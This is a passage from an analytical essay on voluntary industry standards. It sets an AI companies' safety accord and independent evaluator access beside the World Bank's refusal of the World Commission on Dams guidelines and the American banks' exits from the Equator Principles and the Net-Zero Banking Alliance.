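Uptake is probably the best point in the companies' favour. Meta refused the EU Code but signed the accord. In November, Canada, five other governments and ten AI companies backed the Paris call for AI safety and security, in which the companies agreed to allow some independent testing. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed but Google and Meta had not, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. A weaker pledge that Meta and Google will sign could do more good than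 a stricter one they refuse. But it's hard to know how much of the uptake is due to the weak terms. If Meta names a credible auditor in January and lets it publish, the accord will have achieved something the Code didn't.

AI Central argues the opposite, that every signatory already operated all four layers and that the accord demanded less than any of them had publicly called for. Both claims are a little overstated. Meta and Nvidia had been resisting new rules, and it's unclear why the companies would need a deadline to form an internal team if they all had one. The criticism fits OpenAI and Anthropic better. OpenAI was backing the FRONTIER Act two weeks before the lunch, and Amodei had already promised evaluators employee-like access, so the accord added very little for Anthropic.

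AI Central also worries that Congress might one day turn the accord into law. The signatories would then have written rules that suit their own organisations, while smaller companies and developers of open models would have to build the same structures from scratch. 李 reports similar fears about SAFA from within the industry. A well-funded newcomer could probably afford to meet the accord's requirements, so the concern seems more serious for SAFA, whose standards would determine which models need assessment.

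Joint drafting could also expose the signatories to antitrust claims, because they are competitors who agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A standards body that has government backing, or that includes evaluators and other outsiders, might be easier to defend than a group of three competitors.

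Industry standards could also displace stricter ones written by outsiders, as critics of the hydropower industry have said of its assessment protocol. There is no clear case of this in AI yet, but SAFA's accreditation scheme could produce one. If companies agreed to admit only SAFA-accredited auditors, an evaluator that insisted on AEF-1's publication terms might have to drop those terms or lose access. SAFA could just as easily require accredited auditors to follow AEF-1, which would give the evaluators' terms more force than they have ever had. California has passed laws creating a process for validating AI auditors, which offers another way to decide who qualifies, and the companies would not control it.

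## Dams: the World Bank and the World Commission on Dams

The dam industry argued over who should write its rules long before the AI industry did. In November 2000 the World Commission on Dams, which the World Bank had helped to create, published a framework for deciding whether and how to build large dams. The Bank endorsed the framework's values and priorities but refused to comply with its detailed guidelines. That refusal is a quarter of a century old, so its long-term effects can be studied, while it is too early to say much about those of Meta's refusal of the EU Code, which is less than a year and a half old.

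### Why the Bank wanted a commission

Large dams store water, control floods and generate electricity, but they also submerge homes and farmland and block the movement of fish. The Commission estimated that the world had about 45,000 large dams, which had displaced between 40 and 80 million people. By the 1990s campaigners were fighting many new projects, and the World Bank had begun to withdraw from financing dams. Its *Water Resources Sector Strategy* of 2003 records that the Bank financed 3.5% of the dams built in the 1970s but less than 1% in the 1990s, when its investments in hydropower fell by 90%.

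When campaigners and people affected by dams called for an independent review, the Bank first offered a desk study by its own evaluation department. Critics dismissed the study as partial and inadequate, according to Bretton Woods Project's *World Commission report has far-reaching implications* (2000). In 1997 the Bank and IUCN, a conservation union whose members include governments and campaign groups, brought 39 people from all sides to a workshop in Gland, Switzerland. The participants proposed an independent commission, which began work in 1998.

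John Briscoe, the Bank's senior water adviser, was its liaison with the Commission and later the main author of its water strategy. His memoir, *Overreach and Response* (2010), is therefore both a first-hand account and a defence of his own work. Briscoe wrote that the Bank wanted an agreed set of facts and recommendations, so that lenders could reject bad dams and finance good ones without excessive delay. Ambitious managers avoided projects with dams, which were 64 times as likely as others to attract a request to the Inspection Panel, the body that investigates alleged breaches of the Bank's own policies.

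Kader Asmal, then South Africa's water minister, chaired the 12-member Commission. Its members included Medha Patkar, who founded the movement against the dams on India's Narmada river; Göran Lindahl, who ran the engineering company ABB; Jan Veltrop, a past president of the International Commission on Large Dams (ICOLD), the dam engineers' professional body; and Joji Cariño, from an indigenous rights foundation in the Philippines. *The World Commission on Dams + 10* (Moore, Dore and Gyawali, 2010) reports that 53 governments, agencies, companies and charities paid for the work. Deborah Moore, its lead author, had been a member of the Commission.

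All 12 members sat as individuals, so neither the Bank nor any government had a vote as an institution. China withdrew its member in 1998. Patrick McCully, a leader of the campaign group International Rivers Network, later wrote that excluding governments from real power was "vital" to getting a progressive report. Briscoe quotes this as evidence that activists had captured the Commission. But Lindahl and Veltrop joined the consensus, and both signed a letter in 2002 reaffirming the recommendations. Briscoe replies that the moderate members didn't understand how much weight the word "guidelines" carries at the Bank. That may be true of some of them, but it is hard to believe of everyone from the industry.

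### Values, priorities and guidelines

The Commission arranged its recommendations from general to specific, starting with five core values: equity, efficiency, participation, sustainability and accountability. It then set seven strategic priorities, such as gaining public acceptance, assessing all the options before choosing a dam, and sharing the benefits with affected people. Under these priorities it listed 33 policy principles, followed by 26 guidelines for applying them at five stages, from assessing needs to operating the finished dam.

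Few people objected to the top layers, but the guidelines were more specific. For example, everyone with a stake would have to agree on a dam's location and design, and displaced people would negotiate legally enforceable resettlement plans. Developers would post performance bonds before building. Projects would also need the "free, prior and informed consent" of indigenous peoples, who could refuse.

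It was never clear whether the Commission meant the guidelines to bind anyone. *Dams and Development*, the Commission's report, states that it was "not intended as a blueprint", and Asmal described the guidelines as "guidelines with a small 'g'". But Briscoe counted more than 60 uses of "compliance" in the chapter on criteria and guidelines alone, and both he and campaigners read the report as demanding that development banks comply. For years, each side quoted the Commission in support of its own view.

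### The Bank's response

The Bank's president, James Wolfensohn, was non-committal at the launch, saying the test would be whether borrowing countries and project financiers accepted the recommendations. But in April 2001, *World Bank defends its dam policies* (Le Page, 2001) quoted a Bank spokeswoman as saying, "We're happy with our own policies and we think they're enough."

The Bank's formal statement followed in December 2001. It said that the Bank shared the Commission's core values and agreed that the seven strategic priorities deserved promotion. On the guidelines it cited Asmal's remark about the small "g", and offered to help any government or developer that wanted to test them on a project. The 2003 strategy was blunter: "The Bank will not, however, comply with the 26 guidelines." It gave three reasons:

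- Prior informed consent would amount to a veto, which would undermine the state's right to decide in the interests of the whole community.
- On rivers that cross borders, the Bank preferred to work with countries that weren't yet negotiating with their neighbours, whereas the Commission wanted funders to disengage.
- The several stages of negotiation were impractical and "would virtually preclude the construction of any dam".

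Bank officials also argued that resettlement is not specific to dams. Ian Johnson, a Bank vice president, and Briscoe told Water Power Magazine in 2001 that only about 1% of the 305 Bank projects involving resettlement included a dam. The Bank didn't want a separate resettlement law for dams. This was a reasonable objection to putting the rules in a dam standard, but not a reason against offering the same protections to everyone the Bank resettled.

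In AI terms, the Bank's response combined partial adoption with substitution, because it accepted the upper layers but kept its own safeguard policies in place of the guidelines. It also set up a Dams Planning and Management Action Plan, which used the strategic priorities to look at projects in the pipeline and produced a sourcebook on comparing options with the people affected. In its staff slides, *The Dams Planning and Management Action Plan (DAMAP)*, the Bank stressed that the plan was not "an additional set of guidelines, policies, rules". The slides also showed how the Bank had "translated" the seven priorities into its own work, and one of the resulting headings was to implement its existing safeguard policies effectively.

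In July 2002, after the Commission had dissolved, its 12 former members wrote to Wolfensohn to object (World Commission on Dams, 2002). They said the Bank had promised to use its water strategy to bring the Commission's recommendations into its policies, but the draft did little of this. They asked the Bank to justify whatever it left out. The final strategy gave reasons, briefly in its main text and subject by subject in an annex that reprinted the statement of December 2001, so the members got something close to "comply or explain".

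### Comparing the Bank's policies with the guidelines

In its December 2001 statement, the Bank compared its policies with the Commission's recommendations. This makes its claim to share the Commission's values easier to test than most such claims. The Bank found no major differences on environmental assessment, natural habitats, dam safety or cultural property, but it did find differences in other areas.

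| Subject | What the Commission recommended | The Bank's policy in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | All stakeholders agree on the location, scope and design; affected groups sign contracts | Planners consult affected groups and reflect their views; the state decides |
| Resettlement | Displaced people negotiate enforceable plans, with independent dispute resolution if talks stall | Displaced people take part in planning and see the draft plans; no duty to negotiate |
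| Indigenous peoples | Free, prior and informed consent | Free and meaningful consultation; a draft policy would have the Bank and borrower take the results into account |
| Earlier dams | Developers remedy outstanding resettlement problems on the same river before building | The Bank helps with past problems if the borrower asks |
| Shared rivers | Funders withdraw from projects of any agency that builds in breach of good-faith negotiations | The neighbours receive notice; if one objects, Bank staff check that the project won't cause it appreciable harm |

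In most rows the Bank accepted the Commission's aim and rejected the part that would have let someone other than the borrowing government or the Bank stop a project. The Bank could sincerely value participation and still think that elected governments should have the last word. But it also described the Commission's values and priorities as "consistent with Bank practice and policies". Because the Bank believed it already followed these principles, its endorsement is weak evidence that it would have changed anything to honour them.

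The Bank defended its record by quoting the Commission, which had called its policies the most sophisticated of any international donor, but that praise was for the policies as written. Le Page reports a claim by the Center for International Environmental Law that the Bank's own 1994 study found that only one of 192 projects involving forced resettlement had satisfactorily compensated and rehabilitated people. The Bank's spokeswoman said she was unaware of the study. If the figure is roughly right, enforcement was a bigger problem than wording, and the Commission's enforceable contracts addressed it more directly than a promise to implement existing policies.

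Briscoe's later summary makes the guidelines sound more extreme than the Bank's 2001 statement did. He wrote that lenders could not fund a new dam until the problems of "all prior dams" were resolved, while the Bank's statement mentions only resettlement problems on the same river. He also wrote that countries not in good-faith talks with all their neighbours would lose development bank funding for anything related to water. In the Bank's version, the ban covered the projects of an agency that had built a dam in breach of such talks. The Bank thought even this much narrower ban was too broad, and it may have been.

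### Whether anyone could have followed the guidelines

Some opponents of dams agreed with the Bank that the guidelines would virtually stop dam building. Within days of the launch, McCully and his colleague Philip Williams wrote that the recommendations on transparent planning and prior informed consent "would virtually preclude future dam projects". Campaigners who welcomed the report for that reason made it easy for governments to reject it.

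South Africa's water department tried the guidelines on the 60-metre Skuifraam dam on the Berg River near Cape Town. The department had already finished its feasibility studies and public consultations when the report came out. It found that the project complied with the guidelines for the planning stage and would "substantially meet" the rest, Water Power Magazine reported. It also complained that the guidelines were overlapping, open to interpretation and too detailed. The department's director general, Mike Muller, concluded that they worked better as a checklist of good practice than as a list for compliance.

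The department was assessing its own work, and one dam near a rich city doesn't show that Ethiopia or Nepal could have followed the same process. But the result is evidence against the claim that no dam could pass. The Bank cited "experience" for its view and doesn't appear to have tested the guidelines on one of its own projects before rejecting them. It had offered to help governments run such tests, so it could have waited for a few results.

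### Governments, industry and campaigners

After the launch, Wolfensohn sent Briscoe and a colleague to consult seven governments that were building dams. The replies Briscoe quotes, from these visits and from official letters, were hostile. China suggested retitling the report "Anti-dams and anti-development". India said the recommendations were unacceptable and that the Commission had ignored its data on successful projects. Ethiopia rejected the conclusions. Brazil said that treating the guidelines as standard requirements at the Bank would paralyse the financing of new dams, so it may have been willing to accept them as advice.

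The Berne Declaration, a Swiss campaign group, accused the Bank of lobbying its borrowers to reject the guidelines, in a protest letter that 85 similar organisations supported. The Bank denied this, but sources close to the Commission gave Le Page accounts that matched the allegation. Briscoe called the idea that he could strong-arm China, India and Brazil laughable. His objection is reasonable for China, which had left the process two years before the report came out. It is less convincing for poorer countries, which depended heavily on Bank money.

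The governments also had a fair complaint about procedure. According to Briscoe, the Commission had agreed to show a draft to representatives of all stakeholders before finalising it, and didn't. Johnson, who was much warmer about the Commission, also regretted that it hadn't left more time for broad consultation at the end. The Commission had received more than 900 submissions from 79 countries, according to edie's *Nelson Mandela and World Commission on Dams launch ‘landmark’ report*, but giving evidence didn't let governments comment on the rules it proposed to apply to them.

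Industry was divided. Contractors and engineers were among those who first welcomed the report's emphasis on openness, according to ENR's *Dam Commission's Report Draws Broad Support*. Veltrop's former firm, Harza Engineering, supported the report, but ICOLD opposed it. In *Statement from Emmanuel Grenier, ICOLD media manager*, Grenier called the guidelines incompatible with the UN's development goals and said the Bank's 2003 strategy had vindicated ICOLD's position. The International Hydropower Association also disliked parts of the report but joined the follow-up talks.

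Campaigners weren't unanimous either. Some thought the Commission should have called for a moratorium on dams, according to *Follow up to the WCD Report* (Bird, 2004). Jeremy Bird, who had coordinated the follow-up talks for the UN, thought the loudest reactions hid a large middle group that neither endorsed nor rejected the report. Many commercial lenders said nothing publicly, so it would be wrong to count them on either side.

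### The UN project and the lenders

The UN Environment Programme ran the follow-up, called the Dams and Development Project, from 2001. Its mandate was to promote dialogue based on the report's core values and strategic priorities. Like the Bank, it left out the guidelines, which helped to bring back some of the report's opponents. China's water ministry joined the project's forum, and the report was translated into Chinese. Bird attributed this partly to the UN's involvement and partly to the Bank's decision not to add the guidelines to its safeguards. If he is right, full adoption by the Bank might have kept the world's largest dam builder out of the discussion. India's water ministry still refused to engage, although the country's Planning Commission joined the forum.

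The project encouraged national talks in South Africa, Vietnam, Nepal and Thailand, among other countries. South African participants broadly supported the priorities but wanted to adapt the guidelines to local conditions. Such talks didn't always change much. In Nepal, Dixit and Gyawali found, as cited by Moore and colleagues, that officials carried on with unsatisfactory conventional practice despite long and often feisty discussions.

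Several lenders went further than the Bank. The African Development Bank told the Commission it planned to build the criteria and guidelines into its own technical guidelines. The Swiss export credit agency required developers to explain how they would address the seven priorities, and its American counterpart drafted rules that referred to specific guidelines. The Asian Development Bank explicitly supported the guidelines, though International Rivers' *Comments on ADB's Planned Responses* (2002) still found its plans ambiguous. Most institutions endorsed only the parts they liked. The reinsurer Swiss Re, for instance, endorsed the values and priorities, which is roughly as far as the World Bank had gone.

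### The EU's rule for carbon credits

In 2004 the EU gave the World Commission on Dams' guidelines legal force for some hydropower projects. Companies in the EU's emissions trading scheme could meet part of their obligations by buying credits from climate projects abroad, including hydropower. Under Article 11b(6) of the amended directive, a member state approving a hydropower project above 20 megawatts had to ensure that the developers would respect "relevant international criteria and guidelines", including the Commission's. According to a campaigners' briefing on the River Resource Hub, lawmakers at one stage of the drafting deleted a clause excluding incompatible projects and left only a mention in the explanatory text.

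So a standard that the Bank had rejected as impractical became a condition for selling credits in Europe. The condition affected the Bank itself, which was setting up a carbon fund with the European Investment Bank. In International Rivers' *Letter to World Bank on Linking Directive & Carbon Fund for Europe*, campaigners reminded the Bank that credits from large hydropower projects would need to meet the rule.

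The rule's effect depended on who checked compliance. Britain asked project participants for a checklist and a declaration that they would respect the criteria. DEHSt's *Climate protection* (2007) announced that Germany had published a guide for the accredited firms that audit climate projects. Member states later tried to agree on a common approach, and International Rivers objected that their proposal relied on documents supplied by the project's sponsor. An audit is weak when the company controls the evidence. The guidelines' central idea was that affected people should agree to a project, and a sponsor's paperwork is poor evidence that they did.

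The rule also depended on demand for the credits. The EU stopped accepting international credits in its trading scheme after 2020, so the World Commission on Dams' guidelines lost their strongest legal backing.

### The industry's own standard

The International Hydropower Association published its own sustainability guidelines in 2004. They covered several of the Commission's themes, including comparing options, involving local communities, sharing benefits and leaving enough water in rivers. The association then worked with governments, banks and some environmental and development groups in a forum that produced the Hydropower Sustainability Assessment Protocol, which it launched in 2011.

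Under the protocol, accredited assessors score a project from 1 to 5 on each of about twenty topics, where 3 is basic good practice and 5 is proven best practice. There was no overall pass mark, so a developer could publish a detailed and honest assessment with some poor scores and still call itself a user of the protocol.

Moore and colleagues describe the disagreement over this approach. Locher and colleagues thought the forum was building on the Commission's report by producing the practical tool that the report had lacked. Peter Bosshard, a campaigner at International Rivers, argued that the industry wanted the predictability of certified projects without accepting binding minimum standards. He feared that the worst projects would go on as before without such standards. Both descriptions seem accurate. Assessors could apply the protocol to a dam in a few weeks, which the Commission had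 never made possible, but the protocol achieved this by removing the obligation to reach any particular level.

In 2021 the industry moved some way towards its critics by turning the protocol into the Hydropower Sustainability Standard. To earn a certificate, a project must now meet minimum requirements, including on the consent of indigenous peoples whose rights are at risk. Certification remains voluntary, so a developer that expects to fail need not apply. Still, the standard is stricter than the version Bosshard criticised in 2010, which shows that an industry's substitute can become stricter over time, though in this case it took ten years and constant outside pressure.

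### Nam Theun 2

The Bank's support for the Nam Theun 2 dam in Laos, which it approved in 2005, is a good test of whether it practised the values it said it shared. The dam sells most of its electricity to Thailand. It displaced about 6,300 people, mostly from ethnic minorities, and changed the flow of a second river, along which more than 100,000 people lived. The Bank supplied a small part of the money, but private lenders were unlikely to go ahead without the Bank.

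The project did much of what the Commission had wanted. The developer had binding obligations to restore the incomes of the people it moved, and an independent panel of experts visited regularly and published its findings. When the panel judged that the resettlement programme wasn't ready to end in 2015, the programme continued for two more years. This resembles the Commission's idea of making a dam's licence depend on successful resettlement, although by 2015 the dam had been running for five years.

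It fell short of the guidelines on consent and negotiation. The villagers were consulted, and many apparently welcomed the promise of better houses, but the binding agreement was between the company and the government of a one-party state where open opposition is risky. People downstream, who lost fish and riverside gardens, had less protection than those who moved. The Bank had said in 2001 that its policies differed from the Commission's on these points.

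Thayer Scudder, an anthropologist and former member of the Commission, also sat on the Nam Theun 2 panel and spent years trying to make the dam work. He said in 2014 that the project had confirmed his suspicion that building a large dam well is too complex a task, and too damaging to natural resources. This doesn't show that the guidelines would have produced a better dam, since his doubt was about large dams in general. The Bank also knew that people around the world were watching Nam Theun 2, so its care there is probably weak evidence of how it would have treated an obscure project.

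### What the refusal cost

The Bank's refusal mostly damaged its reputation and its relations with its richest members. Briscoe recalls that after one board discussion the American director called to warn that the Bank's position would make it hard for the United States to support the next round of its fund for poor countries. The board still approved the 2003 strategy unanimously. The Bank's lending for water rose from $1.8 billion in 2003 to $6.2 billion in 2009, so the refusal doesn't seem to have hurt its business.

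The Bank gained less than it had hoped from declining to adopt the Commission's guidelines. Briscoe complains that its staff remained so wary of risk that it financed very few large and controversial water projects in the following years, while China, by his count, was financing more than 200 dams abroad. Even if the Bank had fully adopted the guidelines, they would have covered a small and shrinking share of the world's dams. Any standard that works through one lender is limited in this way.

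The campaigners did not get the binding standard they had expected, and spent years demanding that the World Bank comply with all 26 guidelines after it had plainly decided not to. Affected communities lost more, because the standard would have given them enforceable contracts. People who had hoped to use the Commission as a model for other disputes were also disappointed. Nobody had settled beforehand whether the Commission's recommendations would bind the Bank. One Canadian campaigner claimed that the Bank had promised to follow them whatever they were, and Briscoe replied that only its board could make such a promise.

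Opinion on the Commission's influence was still divided ten years later. According to Moore and colleagues, Navroz Dubash thought it had failed if people expected it to produce regulations, but had succeeded in spreading new ideas and raising expectations. Robert Goodland, a former environmental adviser at the Bank, blamed a small and vocal group of critics for sabotaging the response. According to *Debating Dams* in Advanced Science News, Christopher Schulz and Bill Adams reviewed the literature after twenty years and concluded that the Commission did have an impact.

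The values and priorities survived almost everywhere, unsurprisingly, since they required so little. The rule about remedying old dams before building new ones mostly didn't. The most interesting guideline to survive is consent, which the Bank had singled out as a threat to the state. *From Dams to Development Justice* (Cariño and Colchester 2010) credits the Commission with helping to establish consent as best practice, and the UN's 2007 declaration on indigenous rights surely helped as well. The International Finance Corporation, the Bank's private-sector arm, adopted a consent requirement in 2012. The Bank followed in its 2016 framework, which requires borrowers to obtain indigenous peoples' consent when, for example, a project would force them to move from their traditional land. The Bank doesn't require consent to be unanimous, and the rule doesn't protect other displaced people, but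 it applies to every kind of investment project the Bank finances, not only dams.

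## Project finance: banks that left the Equator Principles

The World Bank wouldn't follow the Commission's dam guidelines, but the rules of its International Finance Corporation (IFC) reached many private lenders. On June 4, 2003, ten large commercial banks, including Citigroup and Barclays, launched the Equator Principles in Washington. According to *Banking on Sustainability*, these were the banks' first uniform environmental and social standards for project finance, and the banks modelled them on the IFC's. Project finance is lending for a single scheme, such as a mine or pipeline, where the lender expects the scheme's income to repay the loan.

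Banks wrote the Equator Principles themselves, partly because campaigners had been attacking them over the projects they financed. By the end of 2022, 138 institutions in 38 countries had signed. In March 2024 it emerged that four of the largest American banks had left. Unlike Meta and the World Bank, which declined standards that others had drafted, the four banks had belonged to their own industry's scheme for at least 17 years. They can't easily blame their exit on rules imposed by outsiders, although the signatories had made the principles stricter in 2006, 2013 and 2020.

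### One loan, step by step

Suppose a company wants to borrow $300 million for a copper mine in Peru. The current text, Equator Principles (2020), covers project finance for projects costing at least $10 million, as well as some large corporate loans tied to a project. The bank first assigns the mine to one of three categories. Category A is for projects whose possible harms are significant and "diverse, irreversible or unprecedented", category B is for limited and mostly reversible harms, and category C is for minimal ones. A big mine would probably be in category A, which requires the most checks.

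The company then assesses how the mine could affect people and the environment, including human rights and climate risks, and proposes ways to reduce the harm. The mine has to meet the IFC's performance standards because Peru isn't a "designated country", one of the wealthy OECD members whose laws the banks presume to be strong enough. In neighbouring Chile, which is designated, complying with national law would normally be sufficient.

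The company must also consult the people affected and give them a way to complain. If the mine would take indigenous people's traditional land, the IFC standard calls for their free, prior and informed consent, a requirement the World Bank had rejected as a veto when the dam commission proposed it. But if the company negotiated in good faith and it's still unclear whether the people consented, the lending bank decides whether to accept this as a "justified deviation".

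An independent consultant reviews the assessment and consultation records for the bank and advises on what the company still has to fix. The loan contract then requires the company to carry out the agreed plans. If the company fails to do so and doesn't fix the problem within a grace period, the bank can declare a default. The consultant or other outside experts keep checking the mine for as long as the loan lasts.

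Each year the bank publishes how many deals it closed, by category, sector and region, and how many had an independent review. It also has to submit the projects' names, but only if the clients agree.

### Who checks the bank

Nearly all of this scrutiny falls on the borrower, and the bank itself judges whether a project complies. The small office that runs the scheme "does not carry out any form of assurance or verification" of banks' reports or of how they apply the rules, according to the Equator Principles' *Signatories & EPFI Reporting*. The closest thing to an audit of a bank is an independent review based on a sample of its deals. Each full signatory must undergo one at least every three years and publish a summary, according to the Equator Principles website.

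In 2020 the campaign group BankTrack looked at 37 projects in high-risk sectors that signatories had financed. The principles call for both consultation and a complaints procedure. BankTrack's *Tracking the Equator Principles* (2026) reports that evidence of at least one of these was missing for 24 of the projects, and evidence of both was missing for 16. Much of the paperwork is private, so an outsider can't tell whether nobody consulted the villagers or the consultation was confidential.

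The Equator Principles have no central body to hear complaints that a signatory has broken its promise. In December 2025 campaigners nevertheless filed a formal complaint against the Japanese bank MUFG and other potential lenders over a planned gas project in Papua New Guinea. Six months later BankTrack and its partners reported that the Equator Principles had failed to consider the complaint.

### Why banks stayed out, and why four left

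Banks that never signed don't have to explain why, and their reasons are mostly not on record. Cost is one plausible reason. Scholtens and Dam, in *Banking on the Equator* (2007), concluded that banks used adoption to signal responsible conduct. In a passage that Deshpande quotes in *Equator Principles*, they said adoption wasn't "merely window dressing" because it cost something and many project finance banks hadn't joined. Another study, *Environmental risk management and financial performance in the banking industry*, found that adoption was associated with more lending by banks in developed countries and less by banks in developing ones. A bank in a developing country could reasonably have worried about losing business to less demanding rivals.

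Banks that left gave the clearest justifications. On March 5, 2024, the scheme's website showed that Citi, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan were no longer signatories. When Jessop, Binnie and Kerber (2024) asked for an explanation, all four banks said the principles would continue to inform their work.

| Bank | Joined | Reason given for leaving | What it said about its future conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
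| Citi | 2003 | The organisation's restructuring | Its commitment to best practices in evaluating project risks "has not changed" |
| Bank of America | 2004 | None reported, but it referred to its "ability to make independent risk decisions" | The principles' objectives would stay in its risk policy |
| Wells Fargo | 2005 | The organisation's restructuring | It would consider the principles "where we deem appropriate" |
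| JPMorgan | 2006 | Its own experts and processes made membership unnecessary | Its in-house standards would stay aligned with the principles |

The Equator Principles did restructure in 2024. A new British company, Equator Principles Limited, appeared in January, and the association behind the principles later dissolved, according to Net Zero Investor's *Nordea exits environmental project finance network*. Devex's *Major US banks leave global environmental and social standards group* also mentions changes to the rules for signatories. But Sierra Club's *Big 4 US Banks Abandon Standards to Protect Environment and Communities* (2024) notes that Barclays, HSBC, Deutsche Bank and Royal Bank of Canada were still members, so some large banks evidently found the new arrangements tolerable.

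American banks, unlike most of the others, worried about antitrust law, because Republican politicians had been suggesting that membership of environmental groups could breach it. None of the four banks gave this as its reason for leaving, though a bank's lawyers might well advise it not to. Antitrust risk would explain better than the restructuring why four American competitors left at about the same time.

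JPMorgan added that it was "never bound by third-party dictates or approvals". This is an odd complaint, because no third party could approve or block a loan under the Equator Principles. Membership did impose a public promise not to lend to projects that failed to comply, along with the annual report and the periodic review. Outside the scheme, Wells Fargo can apply the principles where it thinks fit. The Frontier Model Forum describes its members' use of outside assessors in almost the same way. Richard Brooks of the campaign group Stand.earth told Jessop and colleagues that the banks were abandoning "a bare minimum set of standards which banks themselves have set".

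### What outsiders can still check

The public reports appear to have stopped. The latest on the scheme's website are for 2022 for Citi, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo, and for 2023 for Bank of America. Outsiders could use the reports to link banks to particular projects, but could never learn much from them about how well a bank had done its job. The Equator Principles' *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (2022)* shows that the bank helped to finance the Plaquemines gas export terminal in the United States and an oil production vessel in Brazil, and that one of its three project finance deals that year had no independent review. The Equator Principles' *Citigroup Inc. (2022)* lists five project finance deals, four of them by name.

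The British government's export credit agency, UKEF, is still a signatory. It reported seven deals for 2024, with each one's name, category, sector and region, and whether it had been independently reviewed. The four American banks no longer have to publish any of this, and no rule of the "comply or explain" kind requires a former signatory to say which requirements it has stopped following.

Some internal policies remain public. Citi's *Environmental and Social Policy Framework* (2025) still has sections on the activities the bank won't finance and those it treats with special caution. The previous edition, from July 2024, listed "Founding Signatory to the Equator Principles" under 2003 in a timeline of the bank's history. The entry is accurate, but a hurried reader could easily take Citi for a current member. Outsiders can compare these documents with the principles, but the documents don't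 show whether Citi's staff apply the policy to a given loan.

Bank of America's policy shows the risk of relying on such documents. The bank had ruled out direct finance for new coal mines, new coal-fired power plants, and oil and gas projects in the Arctic. Its December 2023 framework replaced the ban with "enhanced due diligence" and review by senior staff (Sierra Club, 2024). Three months later, in March, the bank told reporters that the principles' objectives would stay in its risk policy. However, the bank was still a signatory when it loosened the policy, and membership didn't prevent the change because the Equator Principles don't forbid lending to any industry.

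No study appears to have compared the four banks' project loans before and after they left, so it is unknown whether their lending has changed. The obvious source for a comparison would be the missing reports. Even with them, the comparison would be difficult because the numbers are small and erratic. Bank of America reported three project finance deals for 2022 and 31 for 2023, most of them small solar schemes, according to the Equator Principles' *Bank of America Corporation (2023)*. The four banks together reported 17 project finance deals for 2022, while signatories worldwide reported more than 1,300 deals, including corporate loans.

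The effect on borrowers may also be limited because several banks often share a large loan. If one of them is still a signatory, it has to insist that the whole project complies. The departures matter most for projects that the American banks can finance without a signatory.

### Comparing adopters with other banks

In *The Economic Consequences of Firms' Commitment to ESG Practices*, Amiram, Gavious and colleagues measured what happened when these same four banks joined. The banks signed at different times, so for each signing the researchers matched the bank's corporate loans with loans from banks that signed later or never did, choosing borrowers from the same industry with similar credit ratings in the same year. They then compared how loan terms changed in the two groups. The sample covered 17,643 loans made between 2001 and 2007.

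After a bank joined, the interest margin on its loans fell by about 45 basis points (0.45 percentage points) relative to the comparison loans, or about a fifth of the average margin of 213 basis points. Margins at the two groups of banks had moved roughly in parallel before the signings, which makes it more plausible that joining caused the difference. Among the 1,340 loans whose contracts could be analysed, signing made environmental promises about 19 percentage points more likely. Loans with such promises were also renegotiated or ended early more often after a bank joined, which suggests that the bank was enforcing them. In another subsample, borrowers' scores for reducing emissions rose by about 8 points on a 100-point scale.

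Amiram and colleagues attribute the lower margins to stricter contracts, which made borrowers less risky, and to competition, which forced banks to pass on some of the savings. The headline figure is probably too high. When they controlled for fixed differences between borrowers, the fall in margins shrank to about 20 basis points and was only marginally significant, so part of the original gap seems to reflect which companies were borrowing. With four banks joining during a credit boom, it's also hard to rule out that something else those banks were doing lowered margins.

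The study looks at the effects of joining the principles rather than leaving them, and at corporate loans, while the principles apply mainly to project finance. It is still relevant to JPMorgan's claim that it no longer needed to be a member. Margins fell more at lenders with project finance experience. If the benefits came from expertise a bank gained as a signatory, the bank could keep them after leaving. But Amiram and colleagues also think that signatories took their obligations seriously partly because groups such as BankTrack were monitoring them, and monitoring is harder once the reports stop.

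### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The same four banks also left the UN-backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance, another voluntary scheme, which has since shut down. Founded in 2021, the alliance asked banks to bring the emissions from their lending and investments down to net zero by 2050. It had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley left along with the four around the turn of 2025, amid similar antitrust allegations from American politicians. These six banks and the Canadian banks that quit at about the same time held 22% of the members' total assets, according to calculations in ABN AMRO's *What does the NZBA exodus tell us about banks' climate ambitions?*.

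The alliance then dropped its requirement that members align their lending with limiting global warming to 1.5°C. Portfolio institutional's *NZBA calls it a day with the end of operations* (2025) reports that this decision contributed to the departures of HSBC and the Dutch bank Triodos. In October 2025 the remaining members voted to close the alliance. Its guidance is still public, and any bank can use it without making a commitment.

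Departures from the alliance also help test the kind of assurance that the banks gave in March 2024. When the six American banks left, they said their own climate commitments were unaffected, according to GTR's *Six big US banks pull out of Net Zero Banking Alliance*. Wells Fargo later abandoned its 2050 goal and its interim 2030 goals, while the other five kept theirs, as Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets* reports. Outsiders noticed because Wells Fargo had published dated targets, but it would be much harder for them to tell if a bank quietly stopped considering the Equator Principles.

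The Equator Principles have lasted better, with 126 signatories in June 2026. Commerzbank and the Turkish bank Garanti BBVA joined in 2025. One likely reason is that the principles attach conditions to individual loans but don't limit how much oil or coal a bank finances, so members have less to gain by leaving. Banks are still leaving, however. Taiwan's Bank of Kaohsiung left within about a year of joining, and Nordea, the Nordic region's largest bank, left in spring 2026 after 18 years. Nordea gave much the same reason as JPMorgan, that environmental and social risks were "now fully embedded" in its own credit processes, and promised to keep applying "stringent ESG criteria" to project finance. Its last report listed only one project finance deal for 2025, in the lowest-risk category, so it may have decided that membership was no longer worth the paperwork.

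## Company codes and investment reporting: rules for those who do not comply

No rule governed how the four American banks described their future conduct when they left the Equator Principles. Two other financial regimes have rules on what an organisation may say when it falls short of a standard, and those rules are nearly opposite. A company listed in London that departs from the UK's corporate governance code must say so and explain why. An investment firm that misses any applicable requirement of the Global Investment Performance Standards must not claim even partial compliance.

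### The Cadbury Committee's rule

In May 1991 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the London Stock Exchange and the accountancy profession set up a committee under Adrian Cadbury to examine how British companies controlled and reported their finances. They worried that people had little confidence in company accounts or auditors, and scandals at the bank BCCI and in Robert Maxwell's business empire made this more urgent.

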